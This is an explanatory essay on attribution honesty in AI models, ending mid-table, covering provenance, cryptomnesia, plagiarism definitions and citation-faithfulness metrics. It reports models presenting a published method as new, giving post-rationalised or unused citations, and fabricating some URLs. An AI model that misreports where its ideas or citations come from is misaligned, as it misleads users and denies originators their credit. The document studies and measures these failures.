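# Whether AI systems credit the people whose ideas they pass on

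## What does it mean for an AI system to be honest about whose idea it is?

Attribution honesty means giving readers an accurate impression of whose ideas an answer contains, and saying so when the origin is unknown. Universities and newspapers have long expected this of the people who write for them. It now matters for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because people use ideas from them in essays, business plans and research papers. In *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI*, Stanford law professors Lemley and Ouellette (2025) write that a model seldom copies anyone's creative expression, but its ideas do come from sources, which it is bad at identifying.

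Suppose a user runs a company chatbot and wants to know which of its answers are guesses. She can read what it writes but can't see its inner workings. She asks an AI model for a method and gets a good one: ask the chatbot the same question several times, score how similar each pair of answers is, treat the answers as points in a network linked by those scores, and be suspicious if the network splits into separate clusters. Zhen Lin, Shubhendu Trivedi and Jimeng Sun had already published this method in their 2023 paper "Generating with Confidence". Whether the model has been honest with her depends on what it tells her about where the method came from.

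### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers (the weights) and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. In training, a computer runs a very large amount of text through the network and gradually adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next word or word fragment. Further training turns the network into an assistant that follows instructions. To answer a question, the model calculates a probability for every possible next fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

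Each training document affects the same weights as countless others, and training doesn't store it with its author's name. A model can still reproduce some passages word for word, and it can often name the person who came up with a famous idea, because the name and the idea appeared together in many texts. But nothing in the procedure attaches a source to a sentence as the model generates it.

Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, write the process of generating an output as a conditional probability, P(y | x, E, M, T, θ). The output is y, and x is the user's input. E is outside material the system adds along the way, such as search results. M is the model, T is its training data, and θ stands for the weights that training produced.

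Someone's idea can enter the answer through three of these terms. It can come from T through memorised knowledge, meaning whatever a model can produce from its weights without looking anything up. It can come from E through retrieval, in which the system fetches documents during a task and adds them to the text the model reads. It can come from x when the user supplied the idea herself, perhaps in notes she pasted in and forgot. The model can also combine material from these three sources into an idea that none of them contained, and this fourth origin has no term of its own.

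Any of these could be the provenance of the clustering method, that is, the actual path by which it reached the answer. The path affects who is to blame for missing credit. *The Provenance Problem* (Earp, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) places most of the blame on the user if she fed the model a paper and then failed to check her own sources. If the model retrieved the idea, it can at least in principle be traced to its source, so the missing credit looks like a fault that somebody could fix. If the idea came from the model's weights, everyone involved may be unable to trace it.

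It is hard to tell whether a model has combined ideas itself or remembered a combination someone else made. A model that had learned about repeated sampling and about clustering in networks might put the two together and arrive at the 2023 method without any help from the 2023 paper. A source influenced an answer if the answer would have been different without it, and resemblance alone does not establish that. Earp and colleagues imagine an obscure article, "Smith (1975)", whose argument appears in a model's output but might have appeared there even if Smith had never written it. A text as common as the Bible is at the other extreme of influence, and a well-known paper in a small field is somewhere in between.

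### Three grades of plagiarism

The US rules on misconduct in federally funded health research, which ORI (2025), the Office of Research Integrity, oversees, define plagiarism as taking another person's "ideas, processes, results, or words" without appropriate credit. So the official definition reaches well beyond copied sentences. A finding of misconduct also requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Other definitions drop that condition: Foltýnek, Meuschke and Gipp (2019), in *Academic Plagiarism Detection*, explicitly count unintentional cases. (Whether a model that omits a source it does not know of is being dishonest is a harder matter.)

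Researchers commonly distinguish three grades of plagiarism, and an answer describing the clustering method could commit any of them. Verbatim plagiarism would repeat sentences from the 2023 paper. Paraphrase plagiarism would follow those sentences closely but use synonyms and a different word order. Idea plagiarism would reuse the method, argument or main idea without credit, even in wholly new words. Not every reused idea needs a credit. Martin (2026), in *Automated plagiarism*, points out that a biologist writing about evolution need not cite Darwin, because readers already know whose idea it is. The duty to give credit grows as the idea gets more specific and less famous.

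Most plagiarism detection software works by matching text, which idea plagiarism doesn't leave behind. In *Do Language Models Plagiarize?*, Lee, Le and colleagues (2022) built a detector and ran it on two sets of labelled examples. It caught 87 to 99 percent of the verbatim cases, 72 to 79 percent of the paraphrases, and only 30 to 41 percent of the borrowed ideas. They counted a passage as borrowing an idea only if it condensed or expanded the content of another passage. A method that someone has redescribed from scratch leaves a detector even less evidence.

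This has happened to the clustering method itself. In an earlier study of machine-written research proposals, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced one titled "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification". Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, report that its method corresponds part by part to that of Lin, Trivedi and Sun, who confirmed the match. The proposal used different vocabulary, such as "resonance graph" for what Lin, Trivedi and Sun called a "weighted adjacency matrix", the usual name for a table of link strengths in a network.

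Gupta and Pruthi then had another model, GPT-4o, disguise published papers as new proposals. They gave 36 of the results to Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and to OpenScholar, a search system covering 45 million papers. Neither tool identified any of the sources. Yet when Gupta and Pruthi gave a language model both the disguised proposal and the original paper, it recognised the copying about 89 percent of the time. A reader who has only the proposal must find the original paper before they can see the resemblance.

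### Truth, support, origin and copyright

*Data Citation for Large Language Models* (2026) says that a scholarly citation lets readers check a claim, gives credit, and records where information came from. It observes that work on citation by language models has dealt almost entirely with checking. This focus makes it easy to overlook that an answer can pass a check without treating its sources fairly.

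Whether a claim is true does not depend on who thought of it. The chatbot owner has to ask whether disagreement among repeated answers really is a sign of guessing, and the method can be sound or unsound whether or not its source is credited.

A citation is supporting if its source backs the claim, whether or not the model used that source. A correct answer can still have citations that fail to back it up, a gap that *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) treats as distinct from factual error. A real, relevant source can also fail to support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models on writing research reports with links. For 12 of the models, more than 94 percent of the links worked, and the leading commercial models linked to pages on the right topic more than 80 percent of the time. But the score for whether the linked page supported the specific claim ranged from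 24 percent for the weakest model to 77 percent for the best, Claude Opus 4.5.

A citation can support a claim and still mislead readers about where the system got it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system asked for the capital of Germany, which retrieves one document stating that the capital is Berlin and another praising Berlin's nightlife. A model that already had the answer in its weights may produce "Berlin" from memory and then cite the first document. That citation is accurate but post-rationalised, because the model reached the claim some other way. The model might equally cite the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin". Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it, but readers see the same citation number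 whether or not it is faithful.

Some evidence suggests that models readily cite sources they did not use. *Cited but Unused* (2026) examined claims that open models made from memory even though they had been given passages to draw on. In the four models with 3 to 14 billion weights, 89 to 100 percent of those claims carried a citation, within a few points of the rate for claims that did come from the passages. For these models, a reader can therefore infer almost nothing about where a claim came from by checking whether it has a citation. The samples were small (35 to 70 claims from memory per model), and the largest commercial systems may behave differently.

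Copyright protects expression and leaves ideas and methods free for anyone to use. Talisman's *How to Plagiarize* traces this rule to the 1879 US case Baker v. Selden and to Article 9(2) of TRIPS, the international agreement on intellectual property. A reply that explains the clustering method in new words is therefore unlikely to infringe copyright. Lemley and Ouellette think the law should stay that way, and that academic norms and sanctions should deal with the missing credit.

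### Four replies to the same request

Return to the chatbot owner, and suppose that every version of the reply describes the method equally well.

The model might write, "I've worked out a new technique for you. Sample several answers, link them by similarity and look for clusters." The user will believe that the method is new and that no person is owed credit for it. She could be right about the credit, since the model may have reached the method by recombining existing ideas. But the method isn't new in either case, because the paper describing it came out in 2023.

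Or it might explain the technique and stop. What she concludes then depends on what she asked for. If she wanted a quick fix for a work problem, she probably won't think about where the technique came from. If she asked for a research idea, she will take the lack of a source as a claim that the idea is new, because research ideas are supposed to be new. The "resonance graph" appeared in a research proposal, so leaving out the source had much the same effect as claiming the method outright.

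A third version makes a false attribution. It adds, "This technique comes from a standard survey of forecasting methods," and names a real survey that does not contain the technique. She believes the credit is settled, cites the survey, and has less reason to look for the real source than if the model had named nobody. This risk exists in practice. When Gupta and Pruthi asked models for proposals with citations, the models typically referred to a few well-known papers. They examined only several such cases by hand, so this is an impression, not a measured rate.

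An honest reply depends on whether the model can identify published work that contains the idea. If it can, it might write, "Lin, Trivedi and Sun published this method in 2023." This tells the user that the idea belongs to someone and where to read more, and it is true however the model arrived at the method. "I took this from Lin, Trivedi and Sun" also makes a claim about where the model got the method, which could be false even if the names are right. If the model cannot identify the work, it can write, "I don't know where this comes from. It resembles published work on comparing repeated answers, so it's worth searching there before calling it new." The user then knows that the question is open. This warning helps only if the model reserves it for real doubt, because users would learn to skip it if it appeared in every reply.

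### Who is affected

Missing credit wrongs the originator most directly. Earp and colleagues distinguish two wrongs in plagiarism: one person gets credit she did not earn, and the person who earned it loses it. For academics, the second is a material loss because reputation affects hiring, promotion and funding. The law professor Frye (2020) calls attribution "the coin of the scholarly realm" in *Plagiarize This Paper*.

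In *Aspirational Attribution*, a reply to Lemley and Ouellette, Frye (2026) argues that nobody has shown that attribution rules lead scholars to produce more work, and that giving credit should be voluntary. He thinks models reproduce conventional wisdom, so perhaps we should presume that the ideas they produce belong to no one. That seems right for much of what chatbots write, and it is a fair objection to any demand that they cite sources for common ideas. But it fits the clustering method badly, because that method matched one particular paper in detail and its authors recognised the match. Frye also objects to scholars who want to own ideas, but a reader can want to know whether an idea is new without thinking that anybody owns it.

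The user who repeats the idea may have acted in good faith, but her name is on the work, and a colleague who knows the 2023 paper will complain to her. Disclosing that she used AI stops people from giving her too much credit, but it doesn't correct the other wrong, which is that Lin, Trivedi and Sun get no credit for the idea.

When an idea is passed on without its author's name, readers lose the later discussion of it. Earp and colleagues extend their invented case so that García finds an error in Smith's argument in 1978 and Müller fixes it in 1981. Someone who meets the argument without Smith's name has no way to find either contribution, and may repeat the error or spend months rediscovering the fix. Foltýnek and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, where a correction to an original paper does not reach the papers that plagiarised it. They add that plagiarised results can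 skew reviews that pool many studies to judge whether a drug works.

Novelty is also hard for readers to judge, even when they are experts. In the study that produced the "resonance graph", specialists reviewed machine-written proposals and did not spot where the graph's method came from. They were scoring the proposals for qualities such as novelty and feasibility, and nobody had asked them to look for a source.

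## Can a model be dishonest about a source it does not know?

The system that proposed the "resonance graph" did not mention Lin, Trivedi and Sun. This omission was not dishonest if the system had learned the method without learning who invented it. A speaker is dishonest if she states something she believes to be false, or hides something she knows, in order to mislead. A model that doesn't know who invented a method can't be hiding their names, though the omission may still be bad for the inventors.

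The argument gives the right result for people. A witness who misremembers the colour of a car is wrong, but nobody thinks she lied. Some would go further and deny that a model can intend anything. On this view, which Martin describes and calls reasonable, a model runs through automatic steps without any purpose, so it can only mimic a plagiarist.

However, whether the model knew the source needs checking in each case. Suppose the chatbot owner opens a new conversation, describes the clustering method and asks who published it. If the model answers "Lin, Trivedi and Sun", it had the names available and left them out of its first answer. That doesn't prove concealment, since people also fail to think of a name until somebody asks. But ignorance would be a poor excuse unless the model names nobody, or names a different wrong paper each time.

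### Replies to the argument

A model that really can't name the source of an idea can still mislead a user, but that doesn't make the model dishonest. When a user asks for a research idea, an answer that credits nobody implies that the idea is new, which gives her a false picture if it isn't. A colleague who pitches a half-remembered idea at a meeting misleads the room in the same way, and she may be entirely sincere. Where nobody expects a new idea, leaving out the source doesn't imply originality.

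Another reply is that ignorance can be culpable. Earp and colleagues note that most scholarly codes count plagiarism as misconduct even when it is unintentional, and even the stricter US rules cover recklessness. Someone who calls a method new without checking is careless, and so is a model that has a search tool and doesn't use it before writing "new". This reply doesn't apply when a careful search would also have failed. That might well have happened with Gupta and Pruthi's disguised papers, since the tools they tried couldn't trace any of them. Carelessness is also a different fault from dishonesty, and it is a little odd to blame the model for it when the developer and the user decide whether the model searches.

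The most promising reply is that a model that can't identify a source can still honestly write, "I don't know where this comes from." This is a third option besides the two that the argument from intent seems to leave, naming the inventors or saying nothing. A dealer who buys the contents of old houses often can't tell who painted a picture, but she knows that somebody did, so she labels it "artist unknown." Likewise, a model can write that methods like this one usually come from published work, even if it can't identify the particular paper.

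The comparison with the dealer fails in one respect, because every picture in her shop had a painter, whereas a model's suggestions include common sense, textbook material and perhaps some combinations that nobody has published. If the model can't tell a specific method it has learned from general knowledge, it has to attach the warning to everything or guess. How much this reply justifies asking of a model therefore depends on how well models can make that distinction, which is an empirical question.

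A model that can't trace where its ideas came from has no grounds for saying "I've worked out a new technique for you," because that is a claim about the technique's origin. Not knowing the source is a much better excuse for failing to credit anyone than for claiming originality.

### Cryptomnesia

People also present old ideas as new without meaning to, which psychologists call cryptomnesia. They mistake a remembered idea for a new one of their own because they have forgotten its source.

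Alan Brown and Dana Murphy, then at Southern Methodist University, ran the standard experiments in 1989. Members of a group took turns naming examples of a category, such as sports, with instructions not to repeat one another. Each person then tried to recall her own examples and add new ones that nobody had mentioned. According to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018), participants claimed other people's ideas as their own in 3 to 9 percent of cases. The Marginalian (2014) recounts that nearly all the repeated items came from other students rather than from the participant's own earlier answers, and that people plagiarised more in writing than in speech.

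How often people plagiarise depends heavily on the task. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), participants took turns with a computer partner to find words in letter puzzles, and they plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had. The rate also varied with the delay before the test and with how thoroughly participants had taken in the words.

*Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas*, a 2013 review, gives source monitoring as the leading explanation for why people mistake others' ideas for their own. On this account, memories aren't labelled with their source, so people infer it from details, such as the sound of a voice or the effort of thinking something up, and sometimes get it wrong. Three experiments in *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* fit this account. Distraction, for example, affected how readily people took others' responses for their own. People also make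 the opposite mistake and attribute their own answers to a partner, so these errors seem more like confusion about the source than theft.

It would be rash to carry the 3 to 9 percent over to real plagiarism. Researchers who ran similar tasks pointed out, in remarks that The Psychologist quotes, that people outside the laboratory rarely take turns generating answers in the knowledge that a memory test will follow. Participants may also not care much who first said "hockey". Cryptomnesia may even be rare when people are really trying to invent something. In the experiment behind *In Search of Inadvertent Plagiarism*, participants had to produce truly original material. They repeated real examples of a category more often than chance would predict, but they did not repeat fictitious ones, although a separate test showed that traces of those were still in memory. The "resonance graph" appeared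 in a proposal that was meant to be novel, so aiming at novelty did not prevent the overlap there. (One case is no basis for comparing models with people.)

When a model presents an old idea as new without anyone intending it, the result is the same as in cryptomnesia. But forgetting a source requires having registered it. A participant in Brown and Murphy's experiment heard a particular person say a particular word, and she might later remember the voice. Training leaves a model with no such episode to recall. The Italian scientist Enrico Bucci (2026) makes this point in his newspaper column *Criptomnesia*, where he writes that what remains after training is normally an ability whose origins nobody can look up.

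When a model names an inventor, it is probably using a fact it has learned about the world, just as a student can know that Newton formulated the laws of motion without remembering the lesson. A person who is unsure about a source can think back to where she was and whom she was talking to, but a model whose training never linked a method to a name has to search for the name.

So the analogy supports excusing a model for not naming a source, and the excuse is if anything stronger for a model, which may have had less chance than a person to learn the source. But the analogy doesn't support a claim of originality, because someone who knows that her memory for sources is poor can still say, "I may have read this somewhere."

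### The provenance problem

Earp and colleagues instead compare the model to an intermediary. If you discuss an idea with a senior colleague who read Smith's 1975 article decades ago and has forgotten it, Smith's argument may shape the colleague's advice and lead you to publish a similar argument. Earp and colleagues call this human-mediated cryptomnesia. In the AI-mediated version, a chatbot takes the colleague's place. You haven't forgotten the source in either case, because you never knew it.

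They think that replacing the colleague with a model makes the harm much more common, because an occasional accident between colleagues becomes a regular feature of a tool that very many scholars use. They also think it removes some of the blame. You could blame the colleague for presenting Smith's idea as his own, but they hold that a model is not a moral agent, so blaming or punishing it would be absurd. They borrow the philosopher Andreas Matthias's term "responsibility gap" for harms like this, where no obvious agent is at fault.

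They call this the provenance problem, in which the chain of credit breaks although everyone acts in good faith. Smith still loses something. On their view, plagiarism wrongs a person as a knower because others use her ideas without recognizing them as hers, and that can happen even when nobody deceives anyone.

The gap looks narrower than Earp and colleagues suggest. A company that sells a model for research writing decides whether the model searches the literature before proposing an idea and what it says by default about where ideas came from. If the company knows that the model leaves out credit and does nothing, it is at least as blameworthy as the forgetful colleague. Earp and colleagues do raise the possibility that developers have such obligations, and they suggest that users check AI text against the literature with academic search tools. That leaves the case in which the developer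 took sensible precautions, the user searched, and Smith's article still didn't turn up. The loss of credit may then be nobody's fault, if the article influenced the answer at all.

### Mossel's charge

Elchanan Mossel, a mathematician at MIT, takes a much harsher view. In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026), he contrasts two stories about what language models do. In one, a model has taken in an enormous body of human work and reasons from it to new knowledge. In the other, it retrieves other people's work (by which he mainly means reproducing memorised knowledge) and presents it as its own. He argues that in science the second story describes plagiarism. The same lemma is evidence of reasoning or of plagiarism depending on whether one can point to a near-duplicate in the training data.

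Mossel calls the phenomenon "automated plagiarism" and defines it as misattribution "intrinsic to the generation process" and independent of any researcher's intent. Martin uses the same term, but he likens a model to a human speechwriter who plagiarises, so that the politician who reads out the speech is copying from a copier. He thinks the comparison holds even if the model has no intentions, as long as its outputs do what a plagiarist's do. Both men have dropped intent from the definition of plagiarism. That is reasonable for describing what happens to credit, but it means neither has shown that models are dishonest.

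Mossel writes that models are typically careful not to claim a discovery. When a user asks whether a result is new, the model answers that it could not find it, and the user then declares it new. The misattribution is, in his words, "laundered through the user rather than stated outright". With the clustering method, for example, a model could search for "resonance graph", find nothing because Lin, Trivedi and Sun wrote "weighted adjacency matrix", and truthfully report that. The chatbot owner could then write "we introduce a new method" and believe it.

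Nobody in this story has lied, yet the paper contains a false claim of novelty. So "I don't know of a source" can mislead if the user takes it to mean "there is no source". The model could answer better by giving its search terms, mentioning that other researchers may use different vocabulary, and not treating an empty search as evidence of novelty. "Laundered" is perhaps too strong a word, since laundering normally involves someone who wants to hide the origin.

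Because the training data and the conversations are secret, Mossel argues, outsiders can't refute the claim that a model reasoned its way to a discovery, and by Karl Popper's standard a claim that nobody could refute is not scientific. He asks for four things to be public whenever someone credits a discovery to an AI system:

- the exact code used to train the model;
- the full training data, indexed and searchable;
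- the model's architecture and weights;
- the complete transcript of prompts and responses that led to the discovery.

Searchable data would let others look for an earlier version of the result. Fixed weights would let them repeat the experiment, which they can't do if the company has since updated the model. The transcript would show how much the human contributed. Mossel considers the data the most important and says that it isn't available for any major commercial model, though IBM has released the data, training procedure and model for its Granite family. The transcript is the easiest to supply. Earp and colleagues, writing about ordinary papers, object to publishing whole conversation histories because scholars would work less freely under observation, private material could leak, and one day's work can run to hundreds of prompts. That objection is weaker for a single major discovery,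 because fewer conversations are relevant and the claim is bigger.

These disclosures would help, but they would settle less than Mossel implies. An index helps only if it can match ideas across different vocabularies, which he acknowledges is difficult, and even a near-duplicate would not prove influence. Some testing is also possible despite the secrecy, and Mossel himself suggests comparing how well models answer questions about old and newly derived knowledge. He goes too far in writing as though a discovery needed all four disclosures to be scientifically valid. A correct proof is correct wherever it came from, though the disclosures are needed to support a claim about how the model found it.

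Mossel's evidence about ideas is weaker than his evidence about text. Earlier studies extracted word-for-word training passages from models, and he writes that he expects the same to be true of ideas. He also infers from the widespread use of models in scientific writing that automated plagiarism is present in much of the recent literature. That may be true, but he does not measure how common such plagiarism is.

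The contrast between reasoning and retrieval also overlooks new results that depend on earlier work. Bucci describes how OpenAI's Astra model constructed the first known non-sofic group, a kind of algebraic object, with a decisive step that depended on a 2019 paper by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom. Most human mathematics builds on earlier work too, and mathematicians usually publish the new result and cite the old one.

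### When no credit is due

Mossel concedes that "the recall of common knowledge is no one's to credit". Martin goes further, arguing that people are poor at tracking where their ideas come from. He cites work from the 1980s by MacRoberts and MacRoberts, who found that citations capture only a small fraction of the influences on a scientific paper. He adds that children learn to count without crediting anyone, and that changing other people's ideas enough is a form of creation.

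A model can't reasonably be expected to list everything that shaped an answer, since no scientist does that. A researcher can leave out the textbooks she learned from, but she is expected to cite a paper that her method matches, and to add the citation if she forgot it and someone points it out.

Common knowledge also varies with the audience. Specialists in model uncertainty may find the clustering method too familiar to need a citation, but the chatbot owner has never heard of it and could easily think it is new. A model that omits the source because "everyone knows this" has to be right that the person it is answering knows it too.

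Martin suggests dividing intellectual life into one domain where credit matters, such as scientific papers, and another where it doesn't, with AI free to operate in the second. He puts brainstorming in the second, since people who brainstorm care more about the options than about where they came from. But an idea from the second domain can end up in the first. The chatbot owner might ask for a quick fix and later decide to publish it, when the conversation in which she could have asked about the source may be gone.

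A new combination of ideas deserves credit as a new combination, but others may still deserve credit for its parts, as with the step from Kun and Thom. Someone may also have already published the combination, as with the clustering method.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers can write expectations about credit into the instructions they train models to follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version, which OpenAI has since revised, covers honesty and creators' rights.

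OpenAI's rule against lying extends to omission, which it defines as "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding". The argument from intent applies here too, because a model that can't name Lin, Trivedi and Sun has not deliberately withheld their names. But OpenAI also wants models to express uncertainty whenever this would, or should, influence what the user does. Whether a method is already in print should influence someone who is about to publish it as new. On that reading, OpenAI already expects models to say "I don't know where this comes from", at least in response to research requests. OpenAI does not draw this conclusion itself, and its examples of uncertainty concern things like population figures and difficult sums.

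In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the MD5 hash of "hello" (a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from the text). OpenAI accepts an answer in which the model gives the hash, says it is recalling it, and explains that the hash is widespread on the web in places like programming tutorials. This is a small piece of honesty about attribution, although its purpose is to tell the user how far to rely on the answer.

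But OpenAI also instructs models to leave out inessential details they are unsure of. For a user who only wants to fix her chatbot, an author's name that the model only half remembers is such a detail. Omitting it avoids false attribution, but it also gives her no sign that the method has an author.

The passage on creators says that a model "must respect creators, their work, and their intellectual property rights". Its two examples, a request for a song's full lyrics and a request to get around a newspaper's paywall, both concern access to protected text. None of the passages on honesty, uncertainty or creators asks a model to credit the person who had an idea. When OpenAI asks for citations, they are meant to support significant views on a disputed topic or to validate personal data. It also encourages models to be creative by "combining existing ideas or concepts in new ways", without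 telling them to name the people who had those ideas.

The two rules also differ in strength. Respect for creators is a "root" rule, which nobody can override, but copyright doesn't extend to ideas. The rule against lying could support credit for ideas, but it is only a default, which a business building on the model can explicitly switch off. In OpenAI's example, a company tells its chatbot, Fred, not to reveal that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, the approved reply is that Fred isn't sure.

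## How is faithful attribution measured?

Researchers measure either whether a source supports the model's answer or whether it influenced that answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls these corroborative and contributive attribution. Most published scores are corroborative. A judge can check support with only the answer and its sources, whereas testing influence usually means running the model again.

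### Does the source support the claim?

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a standard called "attributable to identified sources", which later work builds on. A claim meets the standard if an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s", where s is the claim and P is the part of a source that the system points to. The reader also has to know when the system made the claim, because whether a sentence like "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true depends on when it is said.

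A claim must make sense on its own before annotators can apply this test. In one of their examples, a user asks how old Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old". Annotators fill in who "he" is and which album the user meant, then compare the complete claim with the source. They may make some inferences, so a passage that gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date supports the claim about his age without stating it.

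Rashkin and colleagues relied on trained annotators. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) automated the check in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. In their benchmark, ALCE, a system retrieves 100-word passages and cites them sentence by sentence. A smaller model replaces the annotators. It reads a passage and a statement and outputs φ(passage, statement), which is 1 if the passage implies the statement and 0 if it doesn't.

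Citation recall is the share of statements fully supported by their citations. A statement s with a set of citations C scores 1 if C contains at least one citation and the citations taken together fully support s, written φ(C, s) = 1. Otherwise it scores 0.

recall = statements that score 1 ÷ all statements

Citation precision is the share of citations that are not irrelevant and whose statements have full support. A citation c is irrelevant to a statement s if it doesn't support s on its own (φ(c, s) = 0) and the other citations support s without it (φ(C without c, s) = 1).

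precision = citations that score 1 ÷ all citations

Suppose a statement makes two points and cites one passage for each. Both citations count even though neither passage supports the whole statement, because removing either would leave one point unsupported. A third citation would be irrelevant if its passage were about something else. If that passage supported the whole statement, the citation would count even though it isn't needed, because Gao and colleagues didn't want to penalise writers for giving several sources for an important claim.

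If a statement isn't fully supported, ALCE gives all its citations a precision score of zero, even one that supports most of it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can't detect partial support. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same GPT-3.5 answers at 39.5 percent precision under ALCE's definition and 72.3 percent under its own, so precision figures from different benchmarks are hard to compare.

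A system can also get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it. Gao and colleagues tried this, and it is one reason ALCE scores fluency and correctness separately.

Newer benchmarks apply the same idea to research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. DeepResearch Bench, for example, sets 100 PhD-level tasks. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) defines the benchmark's citation accuracy as the percentage of citations that correctly support their claims. This is closer to precision than to recall, since a claim with no citation doesn't lower it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports scores from 78 percent for OpenAI Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. On DRACO, a set of 100 tasks drawn from real use of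 the search engine Perplexity, the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality. The two benchmarks use different tasks and scoring rules, so these scores don't show which set of systems is better.

The same paper reports that these benchmarks don't check whether cited web addresses exist, and that 3 to 13 percent of them are fabricated. If a benchmark skips links it can't open, its scores will be too high. For example, if 10 percent of links were fabricated, a score of 90 percent on the rest would mean that only 81 percent of all citations hold up.

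### Did the source influence the answer?

The simplest test of influence is to take a source away and see what happens. This is the leave-one-out test:

1. Give the model the question and all the sources, and record its answer.
2. Remove one source and change nothing else.
3. Ask the question again.
4. Measure how much the answer has changed.
5. Put the source back and repeat with the next one.

Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, write the result as a difference:

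influence of source i = U(all sources) − U(all sources except i)

U is a score for the answer the model gives with those sources. In their version it is a grade for quality, but it could also measure how closely the answer matches the original.

The test gives misleading scores when sources overlap. Suppose a research tool retrieves the 2023 clustering paper and a later tutorial that explains the same method equally well. If we remove either one, the model can still find the method in the other. Both sources therefore score zero, even though removing them together might have left the answer without its main idea. What the model has memorised can act as another overlapping source, which we can't remove from the prompt.

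A fairer but much more expensive calculation is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Add the sources one at a time in a random order, note how much each raises U when it arrives, and average over all possible orders:

Shapley value of source i = average of [U(earlier sources plus i) − U(earlier sources)]

In the example, whichever of the two documents is added first supplies the method and the other contributes nothing, so each gets half the credit. But an exact calculation needs an answer for every subset of the sources, which means 256 answers for eight sources and more than a million for twenty. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that this is feasible only for a few documents, and that treating them as independent to simplify the calculation is unrealistic because documents that answer the same query tend to overlap.

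Patel and colleagues avoid the repeated runs by having a model score how well each source supports each key point of the answer. Their method takes far less computation, but it measures support, so it doesn't distinguish sources the answering model used from those it merely had available.

Another problem is that models choose their words partly at random, so an answer may change even when nothing relevant has been removed. If a model gives its usual answer 80 percent of the time, a single rerun will differ by chance one time in five. If we then test eight sources that had no influence, with one rerun each, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one will look influential.

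Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, deal with this by asking the question four more times without the source. They count the source as influential if the model gave the answer it points to when the source was present, but gave that answer at most once in the four reruns. They count it as not influential if the answer appears in three or four reruns, or if the model never gave that answer with the source present. They discard cases where the answer appears in exactly two reruns. In my example, where the model repeats its answer 80 percent of the time, the risk of wrongly counting a source as influential falls from 20 percent to about 3 percent. Testing eight sources this way takes 32 extra answers.

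Measuring attribution also requires deciding when two answers are the same. Zhou and colleagues' automated judge once treated "rain" and "raindrops" as different answers to a question about a song, which made a user's suggestion look influential when it wasn't. Most of their questions had one short answer, and it would be much harder to decide whether two research proposals contain the same idea.

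ContextCite keeps the original answer instead of generating a new one, and calculates how likely the model would be to write exactly that text with parts of its sources missing. It splits the sources into sentences and removes a random selection, giving each sentence an even chance of staying. It then calculates the probability p of the original answer and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)), which is easier to fit an equation to because it has no upper or lower limit. After repeating this with different selections, it fits a linear equation, with a weight for each sentence, that predicts the converted value from which sentences were present. The fitting procedure pushes most of the weights to zero, and each sentence's final weight is its influence score.

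In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would have needed 98. This works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. Across three sets of tasks and two small models, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that their method matched or beat leave-one-out and several other baselines. It also handles overlap better, because some of the random selections drop both the paper and the tutorial. But a sum of separate weights can't fully represent a case where either source would be enough on its own.

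ContextCite has two limits that matter for credit. It needs the model's probabilities, so outsiders can't run it on a system that shows them only text. It also tests only the exact wording of a response, and the model might still express the same idea in other words when the source behind that wording is removed.

Other researchers have looked for versions that are simpler or need less computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out, in part by using a smaller model in place of the one under test, but smaller substitutes give less faithful results. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, find the important sentences by comparing the model's output probabilities, without fitting an equation.

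Wallat and colleagues tested citations by adding text instead of removing it. They took a short phrase from an answer, pasted it onto the end of another document, and ran the question again. A model that now cites that document for the same statement has probably matched words rather than used the document's contents. Command R+, a model built for answering from documents, cited the altered document in 12 percent of cases when it was a random one and in 57 percent when it was relevant but previously uncited. The 57 percent figure applies only to these planted cases and is not the share of all citations that are unfaithful.

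Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test and added a control, measuring how often the model cites the same document with nothing planted in it. The control matters most for documents that an answer already cites somewhere. The model cited those in 79 to 90 percent of cases after the planting, down from 100 percent before it. When a relevant document had gone uncited, planting the phrase led the model to cite it in 9 to 15 percent of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions and 3 percent on a set of web questions. The model was much smaller than Command R+ and the scoring differed, so these results don't refute the earlier figure.

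### A worked example

Suppose the chatbot owner asks a research tool how to tell when her chatbot is guessing. The tool retrieves eight documents and writes five statements with six citations. The fourth statement recommends the clustering method and cites document E, a recent tutorial that mentions it briefly. The tool also read document G, the 2023 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun, but did not cite it. The fifth statement, that the method works in every language, cites document F, which doesn't support it.

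| Document | Cited for | Counts towards precision | Removing it changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Statement 1 | Yes | Yes |
| B | Statement 1 | Yes | No |
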